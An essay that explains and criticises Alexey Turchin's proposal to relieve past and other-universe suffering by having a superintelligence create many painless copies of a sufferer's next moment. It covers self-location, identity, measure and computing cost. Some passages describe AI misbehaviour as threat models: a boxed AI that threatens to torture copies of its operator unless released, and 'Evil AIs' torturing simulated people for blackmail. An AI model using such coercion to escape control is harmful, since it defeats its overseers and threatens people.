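# Turchin's Proposal to Cure Past Suffering Through Indexical Uncertainty

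## What Turchin proposes and how the copying works

Alexey Turchin, a Russian transhumanist, proposes using indexical uncertainty to help people who can't be reached by ordinary means because their pain is already over or because they suffer in other universes. He argues that a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could create many copies of such a person's next moment of experience, without the pain. If a copy is as much the person as the original is, she should expect her next moment to be one of the painless ones. Turchin offers this as evidence that the problem has at least one theoretical solution, and he expects a superintelligence to find better ones.

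The proposal grew out of a longer programme. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's profile, *Alexei Turchin*, lists his four plans for immortality: defeating ageing, then cryonics (freezing the dead for later revival), then reconstructing people from recorded data, and finally survival somewhere in a multiverse. He thinks of death as a loss of information, so bringing someone back means recovering that information. Much of the proposal will seem less strange given his view that a person could exist twice.

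### Pain that nobody can reach

Turchin's *Back to the Future* begins with a memory of screams in the night from a burning ground-floor flat with barred windows, where a young girl died. He asks what anyone could do now about pain like that. He also discusses s-risks, which lie mostly in the future. Sotala and Gloor (2017) use the term for outcomes that bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Turchin's main example is an Evil AI, a superintelligence that has torture as a goal or a means. Its makers may have specified its goals badly, or it may torture simulated humans to extract concessions from AIs that care about them.

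He also assumes that everything possible exists somewhere. If so, some universe contains such an AI, however unlikely, and some Evil AI is tormenting a copy of any given reader. No signal passes from that universe to this one. For a rescuer, the girl in the fire and the prisoner in the simulation are in the same position, because nothing done now can affect either of them.

Turchin's proposal starts from observer-moments, each of which is one brief moment of one observer's experience. He writes S(t) for the observer-moment of a suffering person S at time t. A successor moment of S(t) is any observer-moment that remembers S(t) as its immediate past. The proposal relies on the fact that this definition allows a moment to have more than one successor, though we ordinarily assume it has exactly one.

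The proposal also relies on indexical uncertainty. Suppose someone makes 100 copies of a person and shuts each in a box. The boxes are identical inside, but 99 are red on the outside and one is green. Each copy could know all of this and still not know the colour of his own box, because he doesn't know which of the 100 he is. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a rule Turchin takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he should reason as if he were a random one of the 100 copies, so he should be 99 per cent confident that his box is red.

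The person who makes the copies controls that number. If she had put 99 copies in green boxes, each copy should have expected its box to be green. An agent who makes enough copies of you in some place X can give you reason to think that you are in X, even if you started out in Y. In a familiar threat that Turchin mentions, an AI locked in a computer tells its human operator that it has made a million copies of him and will torture them all unless he lets it out. The operator may give in because he can't tell whether he is the original or a copy. The rescue uses the same method to help people. It also applies the reasoning to future moments. If I expect several copies of me to exist in the next moment, my chance of becoming one of a given type is that type's share of the total.

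If everything possible already exists, then for every cancer patient there is already some universe in which the next thing she hears is that her disease has gone. Turchin argues that more such copies of her are still worth making, because these universes make up so small a share that she has no reason to expect to find herself in one. He calls the weight that an observer-moment carries in such expectations its measure. Making more of the lucky copies is meant to shift the measure in their favour.

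### From forum post to paper

Turchin first published the idea on LessWrong, a discussion forum. *You Only Live Twice*, his later paper on resurrecting the dead by simulation, lists the post under 2018 with the title *Preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty, acausal trade and domination in the multiverse*. He also posted a nearly identical text on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*. In that version, he wrote that he would not say he advocates exactly this method, but that it is important to know "we are not helpless" against s-risks.

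The paper came after the forum posts. Turchin, who writes on LessWrong as avturchin, announced in *avturchin's shortform*, a running page of brief notes, that he had uploaded a draft. Version 3, on PhilArchive, cites an October 2020 preprint on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, so it can't be older than that. The date "c. 2019" is therefore too early for this version, and it is also too late for the original idea. The procedure changed between the forum posts and the paper, and some criticisms apply only to the earlier form.

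### The salvation algorithm

Turchin calls his procedure the salvation algorithm. In the forum posts, he numbered its steps 10, 20, 30 and so on, like the lines of an old BASIC program, with "Repeat" at line 80. The original version is as follows.

1. S(t) is suffering in an Evil AI's simulation, in a timeline with no causal connection to the rescuer.
2. A Benevolent AI, a superintelligence that wants human wellbeing, creates 1,000 copies of S(t), pain included.
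3. S(t) can't tell which of the 1,001 she is. By SSA she concludes, with probability 0.999, that she is in the Benevolent AI's simulation.
4. The Benevolent AI gives each of its copies a next moment, S'(t+1), in which the pain starts to fade.
5. Each of these continues along its own timeline and becomes happier and happier.
6. The Benevolent AI merges some of the timelines to save computing.
7. The Evil AI, meanwhile, creates S(t+1), in which the torture goes on.
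8. The Benevolent AI does the same again for S(t+1).

Turchin gave a homelier version to a sceptical commenter on his LessWrong page. A man awaits execution in a remote fortress. Someone makes 1,000 exact copies of him in a safe place. The man should now reason that he is a thousand times more likely to be one of the safe ones than the one in the fortress, and in that sense, avturchin wrote, the copying has saved him. (The commenter replied that the original would still die with certainty.)

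The steps occur in what Turchin calls logical time, which means they follow the order of the reasoning. The two AIs share no clock, and if a successor moment needs only the right memories, it makes no difference whether a computer produces it a second after S(t) or a billion years later. The procedure was designed for prisoners in other universes, but for this reason it also covers the past. Turchin extends it to all animal suffering, including that of dinosaurs.

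In step 2, the Benevolent AI creates a thousand new moments of agony to cure one, and readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to this added suffering. Turchin worked out a fix in his replies to them, and he says in the paper that his peers had "correctly rejected" the original proposal.

In the revised version, the Benevolent AI starts one moment later and creates 1,000 copies of S'(t+1) instead of S(t). Each copy remembers the pain of time t but feels far less of it or none. Turchin gives the example of a woman dying of cancer at 12:00. At 12:00:01, the AI creates 1,000 copies of her who learn that they are cured. If a copy equals the original, then at 12:00 she can expect, with probability 0.999, to be in a healthy body the next moment.

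The later steps remain, with some refinements. The pain declines quickly but gradually, because the chain of moments has to stay consistent enough for the rescued person to still be S. Turchin thinks ordinary human pain could stop at once, and that only the worse torments of an Evil AI would need tapering. The memory of extreme pain may itself be traumatic, so a further step softens the memory.

The revised version changes the kind of uncertainty. In the fortress, the man doesn't know where he is now. If he is a copy already in the safe place, he will go on living there in the ordinary way, with each moment causing the next. The woman at 12:00 is only on her deathbed, and no physical process connects her to the thousand healthy bodies. She reaches them, if she does, only because the people in them remember being her. The revised version therefore no longer creates agony, but it depends much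 more on copy-friendly identity, the view that a sufficiently similar copy is the same person even without physical or causal continuity.

Turchin also considers starting a moment earlier, with S(t-1), before the pain begins. If most successors of that moment are in paradise, the person is unlikely to enter S(t). This protects against falling into hell but does little for someone who has been there a long time, since all her recent moments are hellish too.

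### The arithmetic

Suppose the Benevolent AI makes k relieved copies at each step, while the Evil AI (or plain history) supplies the one successor still in pain. All k + 1 remember S(t) equally well. If they also carry equal measure, the chance of ending up as the one in pain is 1/(k + 1). With k = 1,000, the chance of relief is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. The paper twice gives this as "0.999 per cent", but it should be 0.999, or 99.9 per cent, as in the forum posts.

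If she does land in the painful successor, the Benevolent AI makes k copies of the moment after that, and she faces the same odds again. Her chance of still being in the original timeline after n steps is

(1/(k + 1))^n

With a single copy per step, ten steps reduce the chance that she is still in pain to (1/2)^10, or 1/1,024. The rescuer can therefore use far fewer than 1,000 copies at a time, though this slightly increases the expected pain. With k copies per step, the expected number of further painful moments, even if the torture never ends, is 1/(k + 1) + 1/(k + 1)^2 + ..., which sums to 1/k. That is one moment on average with one copy per step, and a thousandth of a moment with 1,000.

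The figure of 1/1,024 holds only if we calculate the chances one step at a time. After all ten steps, the rescuer has made ten copies, one per step, so there are eleven people, ten rescued and one still in pain. If we treat the sufferer as a random member of that group, the chance of still being in pain is 1/11. In general, counting everyone at the end gives 1/(nk + 1), which shrinks much more slowly than Turchin's formula. The results differ because the step-by-step method assigns half of the total weight to the first person rescued and about a thousandth to the tenth, although each is one mind. For the final count to give 1/1,024, every rescued person would also have to double at each step.

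Turchin's rule for future copies, which divides the chances among the next moments only, favours the step-by-step answer. But he also assumes that measure depends only on the number of copies, which seems to favour the head count. The choice hardly matters with 1,000 copies per step, since both methods put the chance of remaining in pain below one in a thousand from the first step onwards, but it matters a good deal in the version with one copy at a time.

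### Why rescue and resurrection are one technology

The algorithm needs a successor moment for a particular person, but the girl in the fire left no brain scan. For this step Turchin relies on his earlier post *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation*, which builds on two older schemes. The physicist Frank Tipler imagined a superintelligence at the end of time that uses the energy of a collapsing universe to simulate every possible human. In 2006, Paul Almond suggested a less demanding method, in which a technician who has lost a dead person's scan file fills an empty file with ones and zeros from a quantum random generator. If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, all outcomes occur in separate branches, so every possible mind, including the lost one, appears in some branch.

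The drawback is that almost every branch gets garbage or a damaged mind, and the right person appears with a vanishingly small measure. Turchin therefore proposes starting from a general model of a human mind, adding whatever is known about the dead person, and leaving only the remaining gaps to chance. Turchin gives the example of Bob, who wants his friend John back but can't remember whether John's surname was Smith or Simpson, so he lets a quantum coin decide. John Smith then appears in only half of the branches and seems to have lost half his measure. But in another universe the friend was John Simpson, and a second Bob also tosses a coin, so half of his branches contain a John Smith. Across the two universes, neither John has lost any measure. The two Bobs never communicate, but each acts on a prediction of what the other will do, which Turchin calls acausal cooperation. *Classification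 of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, by Turchin and Chernyakov, assigns this sort of work to an AI with the resources of a whole galaxy.

It follows that the Benevolent AI never has to find out who suffered. It generates possible people, and the girl is among them.

Resurrecting someone means supplying a successor to her last moment, and rescuing her means supplying a successor to a painful one, so the two projects are now nearly the same. The moments that need successors also overlap, since anyone in agony may die in the next instant in some timelines and live on in others. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin (2018) had already argued that a large enough universe, together with copy-friendly identity, yields a kind of "multiverse immortality", in which every dying person has a next moment in some timeline.

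Resurrecting the dead and rescuing sufferers still differ in measure. A dead person's original timeline has stopped or is dwindling, so the resurrected copies have little to outweigh. A sufferer's copies must outweigh her next moment in hell. Turchin's solution is to copy her repeatedly. If the resurrecting AI creates just one copy of a person for every second of her life, then by the step-by-step reckoning she has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of still being the original after ten seconds. Resurrection done often enough therefore also rescues sufferers, and Turchin concludes that there will be "just one technology", with no second population of saved people to reconcile with the first.

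In *You Only Live Twice*, Turchin had already addressed the fear of being resurrected by a hostile AI. He answered that benevolent AIs could outnumber hostile ones and draw their victims away by copying them, though he called the idea controversial and said it needed patching.

### A nanobot through a wormhole

The paper also makes a separate suggestion that doesn't depend on counting copies. If a wormhole to the distant past existed, its opening would probably let through nothing larger than a single nanobot. That nanobot could replicate, spread to Earth, live undetected in people's brains, and switch off suffering whenever it became unbearable. Even secret interference would alter later history a little, so Turchin concedes that the senders would be saving the past of another, similar world, and would have to hope that travellers very like themselves had already saved the senders' own past.

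## Why copies should change what a sufferer expects

Odds of 1,000 to 1 help a dying woman only if she has reason to count the thousand cured people among her possible futures. Turchin argues from three premises that she does.

1. The self-sampling assumption, so the chance of each outcome is its share of the copies.
2. Copy-friendly identity, so a later moment is hers if it remembers her present one.
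3. Measure depends only on the number of copies, so a thousand copies carry a thousand times the weight of one.

If the first premise is false, the cured people may exist, and may even be her, but she has no reason to put her chance of relief at 0.999 rather than some other number. If the second is false, the AI has created a thousand cured people who are not her. If the third is false, a thousand digital copies could count for less than one body in pain.

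### Where am I now, and where will I be next?

The philosopher Adam Elga defended equal odds between duplicates in "Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief". *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Jones and Müller, 2024) retells his story. Dr. Evil, safe on the Moon, threatens to destroy the Earth. A defence force then writes to him that it has made an exact duplicate of him, who is reading the same letter, and that it will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga thinks that whoever reads the letter should assign a 50 per cent chance to being the duplicate, and so should surrender.

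Elga's argument uses an unrelated coin toss. Suppose the reader learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Dr. Evil, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. Elga thinks learning this should not change the reader's confidence in heads, which was one half. But if he had been 90 per cent sure of being Dr. Evil, he would now have to be 90 per cent sure of heads. His confidence in heads stays at one half only if he had thought he was equally likely to be Dr. Evil or the duplicate.

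Jones and Müller are agnostic about this. If we replace the two identities with "I won the lottery" and "I lost", the same sort of news makes tails almost certain, although the lottery has nothing to do with the coin. Elga's argument therefore needs a prior intuition that the duplicates should be treated equally.

Even if we grant him that, his rule covers only people who can't tell their situations apart at the time they are reasoning. Turchin's original algorithm met this condition because it made 1,000 copies of S(t), including the pain, but the revised one doesn't. At 12:00 the woman knows that she is on her deathbed, and the Benevolent AI has made no copies of that moment. (If everything possible exists, there are other copies of it elsewhere, but the AI adds none.) A second later she has 1,001 successors, and each can tell which sort she is by whether she is in pain.

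Jones and Müller notice the same gap in their own example. A woman called Freya goes to sleep and two copies of her wake, one in a blue room and one in a green room. Strictly, Elga's rule doesn't cover what Freya should expect beforehand. To fill the gap, they suggest imagining the moment when both copies exist but haven't opened their eyes. Each copy should then assign a 50 per cent probability to being in each room, and if Freya expects to become one of them, she should assign the same probabilities in advance.

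Turchin can't easily use this reasoning, because it requires a moment when the rescued copies feel exactly what the one still in torment feels, which is pain. The Benevolent AI would have to create a thousand more instances of pain, which Turchin revised the algorithm to avoid. The revised argument therefore needs a separate rule for expecting one successor rather than another, and Turchin looks for it in his theory of identity.

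### Identity as memory

Turchin thinks that memory alone links a moment to its successors, and that this is close to how we work out who we are in ordinary life. But this view doesn't determine how likely each successor is.

Philosophers who take copying seriously disagree about that, as Jones and Müller's survey shows. Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, whatever causes it, so memories made by a machine would be enough. This is very close to Turchin's premise. But Parfit also held that when a person has several continuers, there may be no answer to which of them she will be, and then it is hard to see what the 0.999 is a probability of. Theodore Sider holds that a person is a momentary stage, and that "I will be cured" means that some later counterpart of this stage is cured. On this view, the woman can truly say at 12:00 both that she will be cured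 and that she will still be in agony.

David Lewis's view suits Turchin best. Lewis took a person to be a whole series of stages, so people who later diverge can share their earlier stages. On this view, 1,001 people share the deathbed at 12:00, and each could wonder which of them she is. That would restore the uncertainty the revision removed. Turchin doesn't appeal to Lewis here, and he would still have to show that stages can belong to one person with no causal link between them.

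Turchin also defends the premise by asking what follows if it is false. A future Evil AI can torture the dead only by recreating them. If identity requires continuity of consciousness, the recreated victim is someone else, and death is a permanent escape. If an immaterial soul carries identity, Turchin thinks God probably exists too, and a benevolent God could stop the torture. So any theory of identity that allows the dead to be tortured also allows them to be rescued.

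This addresses only one fear. The girl in the fire suffered without anyone copying her, and an Evil AI could torment people who are alive when it arrives. If copy-friendly identity is false, their pain is just as real and the cure doesn't work. Turchin also sets aside "empty individualism", the view that no self lasts from one moment to the next, because on that view "it is not me who will suffer", though someone still would.

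### Does the original still suffer?

The LessWrong commenter who rejected the fortress example took the opposite view of identity. The commenter argued that copying the condemned man would create 1,000 new minds who felt saved, while the original still went to his execution. Copying can double a person's continuity without moving it, on this view, and the prisoner would wake up in the safe place only if his consciousness travelled there.

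Turchin answered that it doesn't need to travel because it is already there, just as water remains in one bottle when another breaks. He also objected that tying identity to causal connection comes close to believing in a soul. This objection is weak because a brain's persistence from one second to the next is an ordinary physical process, and one can think it matters without believing in souls.

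The bottle analogy works better for death than for pain. If the worry is death, one surviving copy is enough, just as one intact bottle is enough to save the water. But the copy in the Evil AI's simulation still exists and goes on suffering. Turchin can accept this because he claims only that the sufferer at time t should expect to be somewhere else at t+1. That requires the relieved copies to outweigh the one in pain, so he needs the third premise.

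### How much does a copy weigh?

Turchin gives several reasons why measure may not be a simple count of copies. Copies in different quantum branches count in proportion to the weight of their branch. Minds that run on more energy might count for more, since one could think of each as several thinner minds running in parallel. A digital copy might count for less than a biological brain. If each digital copy has w times the weight of the original, the chance of relief with k copies is kw/(kw + 1). With 1,000 copies and a w of 1/1,000, the chance is one half. The rescuer can make up for a small w by making more copies, but not for a w of zero. Turchin assumes that a superintelligence will solve the measure problem.

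Infinitely many copies pose a harder problem because, as Jones and Müller point out, they can't all have equal odds. Turchin's assumption that everything possible exists makes an infinite number hard to avoid. Odds of "a thousand to one" then require a way to weigh one infinite set against another, which counting alone doesn't provide.

Identical copies may also add nothing to the odds. Nick Bostrom's "Quantity of Experience" asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences or one. If they have one, a thousand identical cured copies count once, and the chance of relief falls to a half. The rescuer could avoid this by making the copies slightly different, as Turchin suggests in another context, or by repeating the procedure with one copy at a time. But Turchin's bottle analogy seems to fit the view that there is one experience, since the same water is supposed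 to be in both bottles, while his odds of 1,000 to 1 require identical copies to count separately.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's "The Anthropic Trilemma" shows what follows if copies change what a person should expect. A lottery player arranges that, if his ticket wins, many copies of him will experience the win and then merge back into one person. If more copies mean a greater chance of being one of them, he should expect to win, even though the draw itself is unchanged. Turchin lists four possibilities: this "anthropic magic" works, probabilities behave inconsistently, personal identity is arbitrary, or extra copies don't add weight to an experience. Only the first gives the dying woman a stable expectation of relief. If probabilities are inconsistent, she might expect relief at 12:00:01 and lose that expectation when the AI merges her copies to save computing. Turchin admits that his rescue is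 like winning this lottery and that he needs the magic to work.

Jones and Müller prove a related result. Freya and her friend Wigner fall asleep in a laboratory, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Freya wakes as M copies; if tails, as one. Wigner wakes as one person either way. Suppose Freya gives equal odds to being each of her duplicates, and her predictions don't change when she learns which of several identically treated copies she is. Then her probability for tails is 1/(M + 1), while Wigner's is still one half, even though they know the same facts and use the same theory. The two assumptions about Freya therefore can't both hold if people in that position may rely on each other's predictions. Turchin's rescue seems to need a similar disagreement between a patient and the nurse at her bedside. With the same information, the nurse should be almost certain that the patient's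 pain will continue, while the patient should be almost certain that it won't.

### Doing without the odds

Some philosophers would refuse to give the woman any odds. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about one's location. Someone who wakes without a clock has what Adlam calls superficially self-locating uncertainty. They don't know what time it is, but a biological process determined when they woke, so their estimate can be better or worse. Dr. Evil's uncertainty is purely self-locating, because he may know every physical fact about both men and still not know which he is. No process placed him in one of the two bodies, so no odds he gives can be more accurate than any others.

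Defenders of equal odds often reply that people who use those odds win the most bets. Adlam answers that this depends on whose winnings one wants to add up. Suppose five copies of a person lie in comas for a year, with the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 assigned to them at random, and each gets food in proportion to its number. When they wake, each must bet on which number it has. If they want the most winnings over all five copies, they should all bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to its body mass, they should all bet on 10. In general, if they care about copy i by an amount c_i, they should bet as if the probability of being that copy were c_i divided by the sum of all the c's. This "probability" only reflects how much they care about each copy, which Adlam argues rationality doesn't determine. She also rejects the principle of indifference as a basic rule of rational belief.

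Adlam doesn't discuss Turchin, so applying her view to his proposal is an inference. Her view applies directly to his original version. On her view, S(t) may assign a probability of 0.999 to being in the Benevolent AI's simulation, but 0.001 would be just as rational. The revised version involves no pure self-locating uncertainty, because the successors feel different from one another. But Adlam's point about the missing process still applies, since no physical process carries the woman from her deathbed into one healthy body rather than another.

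Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory goes further and replaces such probabilities with choices. An agent asks which policy would have the best results, given that all her copies will follow it. Turchin replies that someone in agony has almost no choices to make, has no mental energy for universal altruism, and only wants her own pain to stop. He is right about the sufferer, but the Benevolent AI is the agent with a choice here. Under Armstrong's approach, it would decide by comparing outcomes, without asking where the sufferer should expect to be.

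Turchin then falls back on philosophical uncertainty. He thinks a sufferer who isn't sure which theory is right would still give the trick a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working, and many cancer therapies have lower success rates. He doesn't derive this range, and it measures confidence in an argument, whereas a therapy's success rate comes from counting patients who got better.

### Charlie and the pink rabbit

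Markus Müller, the physicist who wrote the Freya paper with Jones, agrees with much of Turchin's picture but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Under the theory he sets out in *Algorithmic idealism* (2025), a person at a given moment is an abstract pattern, which he calls a self state, and isn't located in any one of the brains or computers that realise it. Her next experience is a matter of chance, with the probabilities an ideal method of induction would predict from her present state. Regularities tend to continue, and the number of copies doesn't matter. McQueen and Müller state the rule in *Realism about the external world* (2026) as "prioritize induction over counting".

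Müller illustrates this with Charlie, who lives in a simulation on your desk. You place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house, and the Charlie on your screen is astonished. But the rabbit hasn't changed the self state Charlie was in just before it appeared, and induction from that state predicts an ordinary day. So Charlie herself will probably go on living in a world without the rabbit, while the figure on the screen has become someone else, whom Müller calls a changeling. For the same reason, he thinks switching off a closed simulation leaves its inhabitants essentially unaffected.

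Müller doesn't discuss Turchin's proposal either, but the theory probably undermines it. If a woman has terminal cancer at 12:00, induction from her state predicts more pain rather than a sudden cure, and a million cured copies wouldn't change that. People already in torment would therefore have nothing to hope for from copies. The theory would also remove Turchin's fear of hostile copying, because an Evil AI couldn't capture happy people by copying them into hell.

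It is uncertain how much weight this deserves. In the August 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Idealism I*, Sienicki stresses that Müller's strongest theorems hold only for a preliminary model in which self states never lose information. That model doesn't cover Turchin's rescued people, because the AI softens their memories of pain. Sienicki also warns that two realisations of the same information needn't be the same person.

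McQueen's objection to Müller also applies to Turchin. If selves exist in addition to momentary states, and each self jumps from one state to the next, then the states in which no self lands are empty, and a friend could be talking to a mindless shell. If there are only the states, it is unclear what the chances are chances of. Turchin rejects souls, so he can't say that one thing leaves the deathbed and lands in one of 1,001 bodies, but "her chance of ending up cured" seems to describe exactly that.

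### People who remember long agony

Some people have burned for minutes and lived to remember it. If rescuers supply relieved successors for every unbearable moment, a person in agony should be very unlikely to experience another such moment, and remembering many in a row should be almost impossible. Turchin replied on LessWrong that such a survivor is only one very improbable chain of experience among infinitely many. He compared her to a billionaire who remembers always having been good at business, although a random person from the past would most probably have ended up poor.

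On Turchin's account, the original timeline still exists and contains people who remember the whole ordeal. An onlooker in that timeline should expect to meet them whether or not the rescue works, so their testimony gives the onlooker no evidence about whether it does. This reasoning works for everyone except the survivor.

The survivor has different evidence. With one copy per step, her chance of remembering ten further steps of agony is 1/1,024 if the rescue works. If it doesn't, and the fire lasts that long, she is certain to remember them. If she began with Turchin's upper figure of 50 per cent for the trick working, her memory should reduce it to about 0.1 per cent. His lower figure of 10 per cent should fall to about 0.01 per cent. If she instead counts everyone at the end equally, her chance of being the one still in pain is 1/11, so her memory is weaker evidence against the rescue.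 Turchin would let the AI skip moments when the pain is bearable for a couple of seconds, but this doesn't help much. Ten steps at two-second intervals take only twenty seconds, and he puts a death by fire at about ten minutes of agony.

The billionaire comparison doesn't remove this difficulty. Economics predicts a few billionaires, and a billionaire learns little about economics from being rich, because no rival theory makes his wealth a thousand times more likely. But the survivor's experience is that much more likely if nobody is rescuing anyone. Turchin could say that her memories are false, but when the commenter asked, he said he didn't mean that.

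Turchin could also deny that a person's own experience is evidence about where most of the copies are. But he relies on that kind of evidence when he argues that Evil AIs can't control most of the multiverse because he and most other people aren't in torment now. A burn survivor can reason the same way about the rescuers.

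## Computing power, rival AIs and the comparison with Roko's basilisk

Even if relieved copies change what a sufferer should expect, a machine still has to run them. Turchin's basic version calls for 1,000 new lives for each moment of suffering, and he wants each life to continue happily forever.

Turchin gave rough figures on LessWrong to the commenter who had rejected the fortress example. He allowed 100 simulated lives for each second of agony, so a person who burns to death over ten minutes, or 600 seconds, would need 60,000. At 100,000 simulations each, 10 billion people would need 10^15. Turchin thought that a single Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that collects all the energy of a star, could run that many. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so 10^16 would be closer, but a factor of ten hardly matters at this scale.

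The estimate assumes that the AI knows whom to rescue, but it doesn't. Turchin also assumes modal realism, the view that everything possible exists, which makes the task even larger. Every possible person would then be in torment in some universe, so Turchin concludes that the rescuers have to cover every possible mind.

### Sharing the work between universes

The AI would generate these minds at random, as in Turchin's resurrection proposal. Turchin takes a mind to be about 10^15 bits of data, so a random file has a 1 in 2^(10^15) chance of matching a given person. A general model of the mind and surviving records would improve the odds. But if gigabytes of information about someone are still missing, he estimates in *Resurrection of the dead via multiverse-wide acausal cooperation* that recreating that person takes about 10^(10^9) random generators. This is a 1 followed by a billion zeros,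 while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms.

He therefore relies on the kind of acausal cooperation that the two Bobs used to bring back John. If the AI in every universe creates one random person for each of that universe's dead, then over enough universes everybody is created about as often as they died. This brings the number of lives each AI must create back to something like 10^15. Each AI rescues roughly as many people as suffered in its own past, though nearly all of them lived elsewhere.

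It is unclear why an AI would do its share, a problem that resembles the prisoner's dilemma. In the example on LessWrong's reference page, two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Players who follow causal decision theory weigh only what their choice will cause, so they both defect and get $1 each. But if the players are exact copies, they will choose alike, so they get either $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better.

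Turchin's AIs would have to reason like the copies. Each can only infer that AIs like itself will reach the same decision, since helping strangers cannot cause other AIs to rescue its own dead. Turchin admits that some AIs may create nobody and leave the work to others, and he suggests that AIs with more resources could estimate how many will do this and make up the difference. The temptation to do so should also be weaker than in the standard dilemma, because a Benevolent AI that cares about anyone in pain gets something it wants by rescuing a stranger.

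A LessWrong user called MakoYass raised the more practical objection that filling the gaps in a mind at random mostly produces people who could never have lived, with inconsistent memories and skills they never practised. To get real people, the AI would have to simulate real histories, which MakoYass guessed might take several billion stars for a billion years. Turchin replied that the AI could instead run one simulation of the human past that fits everything known, and fill in the rest of the history at random. He expected this to need less than 1,000 years and a small fraction of one star's energy.

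MakoYass still doubted that anyone could tell how many of the resulting lives would be fictional. This matters for the rescue as well as for resurrection. If most of the simulated histories hardly ever happen in the multiverse, most of the computing power goes to simulating people with very little measure, and the girl in the fire gets fewer copies than calculated.

### Making each rescue cheaper

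Turchin would limit the rescue to unbearable pain, which he defines as a combination of intensity, duration and expected endlessness that would lead a person to rationally choose suicide. Being on fire qualifies, but childbirth or a night of toothache doesn't. Turchin also wants to include dinosaurs. Since they can't rationally choose suicide, he would need another threshold for animals, which his estimate of 10^15 leaves out.

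If the pain is bearable for two seconds, rescues could be spaced two seconds apart, and ten minutes of burning would take 300 of them. With one copy per rescue, she needs 300 lives instead of 60,000.

Most of the computing power is needed after the rescue, because the rescued people go on living. Turchin would let copies of the same person merge once they are safe, so that the AI maintains one life instead of hundreds. A reader on LessWrong wanted to go further and fuse everyone into one simple state of bliss, which would need very little computing power. Turchin thought this would be close to death and preferred mergers that preserve personal identity.

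In the comments on *Curing past sufferings and preventing s-risks via indexical uncertainty*, Turchin also suggested that AIs could cap the resources they use to cure past suffering, or use a random generator to exempt some timelines from the task. That would leave resources for other good things, but it would make the rescuers weaker against any opponents.

### When an Evil AI copies people back

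An Evil AI can use the same method in reverse. Suppose the Benevolent AI makes k relieved successors of a painful moment, and an Evil AI adds m tortured ones to the one that was coming anyway. If they all carry equal measure, the chance of rescue is

k/(k + m + 1)

With k = 1,000 and no opposing AI, the chance of relief is the familiar 0.999. If the Evil AI also makes 1,000 copies, the chance falls to about one half, and if it makes a million, to about 0.001. The version that needs less computing power does much worse, because one relieved copy against 1,000 tortured ones gives a chance of 1 in 1,002.

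An Evil AI can also make tortured successors for people who are already safe, so no rescue is permanent. Turchin answers that the Benevolent AI would rescue them again almost immediately. If relieved successors outnumber tortured ones by a million to one at every moment, each person would spend about a millionth of her time in torture, or roughly half a minute a year in scattered moments. Turchin might call that bearable. At a thousand to one, the torture would last almost nine hours a year.

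The outcome depends on how much computing power benevolent AIs have compared with evil ones. Turchin assumes that benevolent AIs have a million times more in total. Since he expects any one AI, good or evil, to end up with about the resources of one observable universe, benevolent AIs must control about a million times more universes than evil ones.

Modal realism doesn't support this assumption, because it guarantees partners in other universes to torturers as well as rescuers. Turchin admits that an Evil AI could use almost the same machine as the rescuers. It would generate random files, check whether each one describes a mind, and put any mind it found in the conditions that mind would hate most. The outcome depends on which side has more machines.

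The argument that Evil AIs are rare is better. Turchin expects them to come from very unlikely mistakes, such as a minus sign in place of a plus in a benevolent AI's goals. Such a mistake can happen only when someone has almost built a benevolent AI. If it spoils one such project in a million, there should be about a million Benevolent AIs for each evil one. AIs that painlessly kill everyone don't affect the ratio, because they make no copies. But nobody knows how often the sign error would occur, and the argument doesn't account for AIs that torture simulated people as blackmail. These AIs would have more targets if there were more Benevolent AIs. Turchin thinks such blackmail works mainly between AIs in the same universe, which would limit the problem but doesn't establish a ratio of a million to one.

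Turchin also argues that Evil AIs may be unable to cooperate, since they could be evil for different reasons. Even if they tried, Benevolent AIs could work out the same acausal deal, so they would know which victims had been chosen and could protect them. This would stop Evil AIs from secretly coordinating against particular people, but an AI that simply wants to torture someone doesn't need a deal. It can pick minds at random, and many such AIs working separately will cover the possible victims just as the rescuers do.

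Turchin's last reason is that most people aren't in agony now, which is reasonable evidence against the worst case. If 99 per cent of observers were in hell, the chance of having a bearable life would be only 1 in 100. But this evidence does little to distinguish the milder possibilities. The chance would be 0.9 if 10 per cent of observers were in hell and almost 1 if one in a million were, so having a bearable life hardly helps us decide between them. Turchin needs the proportion to be something like one in a million.

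Most people aren't in paradise either. If Benevolent AIs use most of the available matter for rescued people who live happily forever, a typical observer should be one of them. Turchin could reply that the rescues are still in our future, but so are the Evil AI's tortures, in which case our present comfort isn't evidence about either kind of AI.

### One universe for one victim

Turchin concedes that an Evil AI could succeed by using all the resources of its universe to torture one randomly chosen person. Suppose the rescuers control a million universes and have 10 billion people to protect. They can devote one ten-thousandth of a universe's computing power to each person, while the Evil AI devotes a whole universe's computing power to its victim. The victim's chance of rescue is about 1 in 10,000, even though the rescuers have a million times more computing power overall. Turchin says the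 rescuers may find an answer but doesn't offer one.

Turchin may be conceding too much. If the Evil AI uses a quantum generator to choose, each of the 10 billion people is the victim in branches with one ten-billionth of the total weight. Across all the branches, the rescuers still have their million-to-one advantage for every person. He relies on the same reasoning when he says that quantum coins give each John exactly his share of measure. If the Evil AI chooses by a rule instead, a Benevolent AI might work out the rule. The attack succeeds only if the choice is neither spread over branches nor predictable.

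Turchin describes the general situation as an acausal war in which each side tries to control as many observer-moments as it can. Every AI then has a reason to run more simulations and to increase the measure of the minds in them, so an AI facing a serious opponent probably could not save computing power by running single copies and spacing out rescues.

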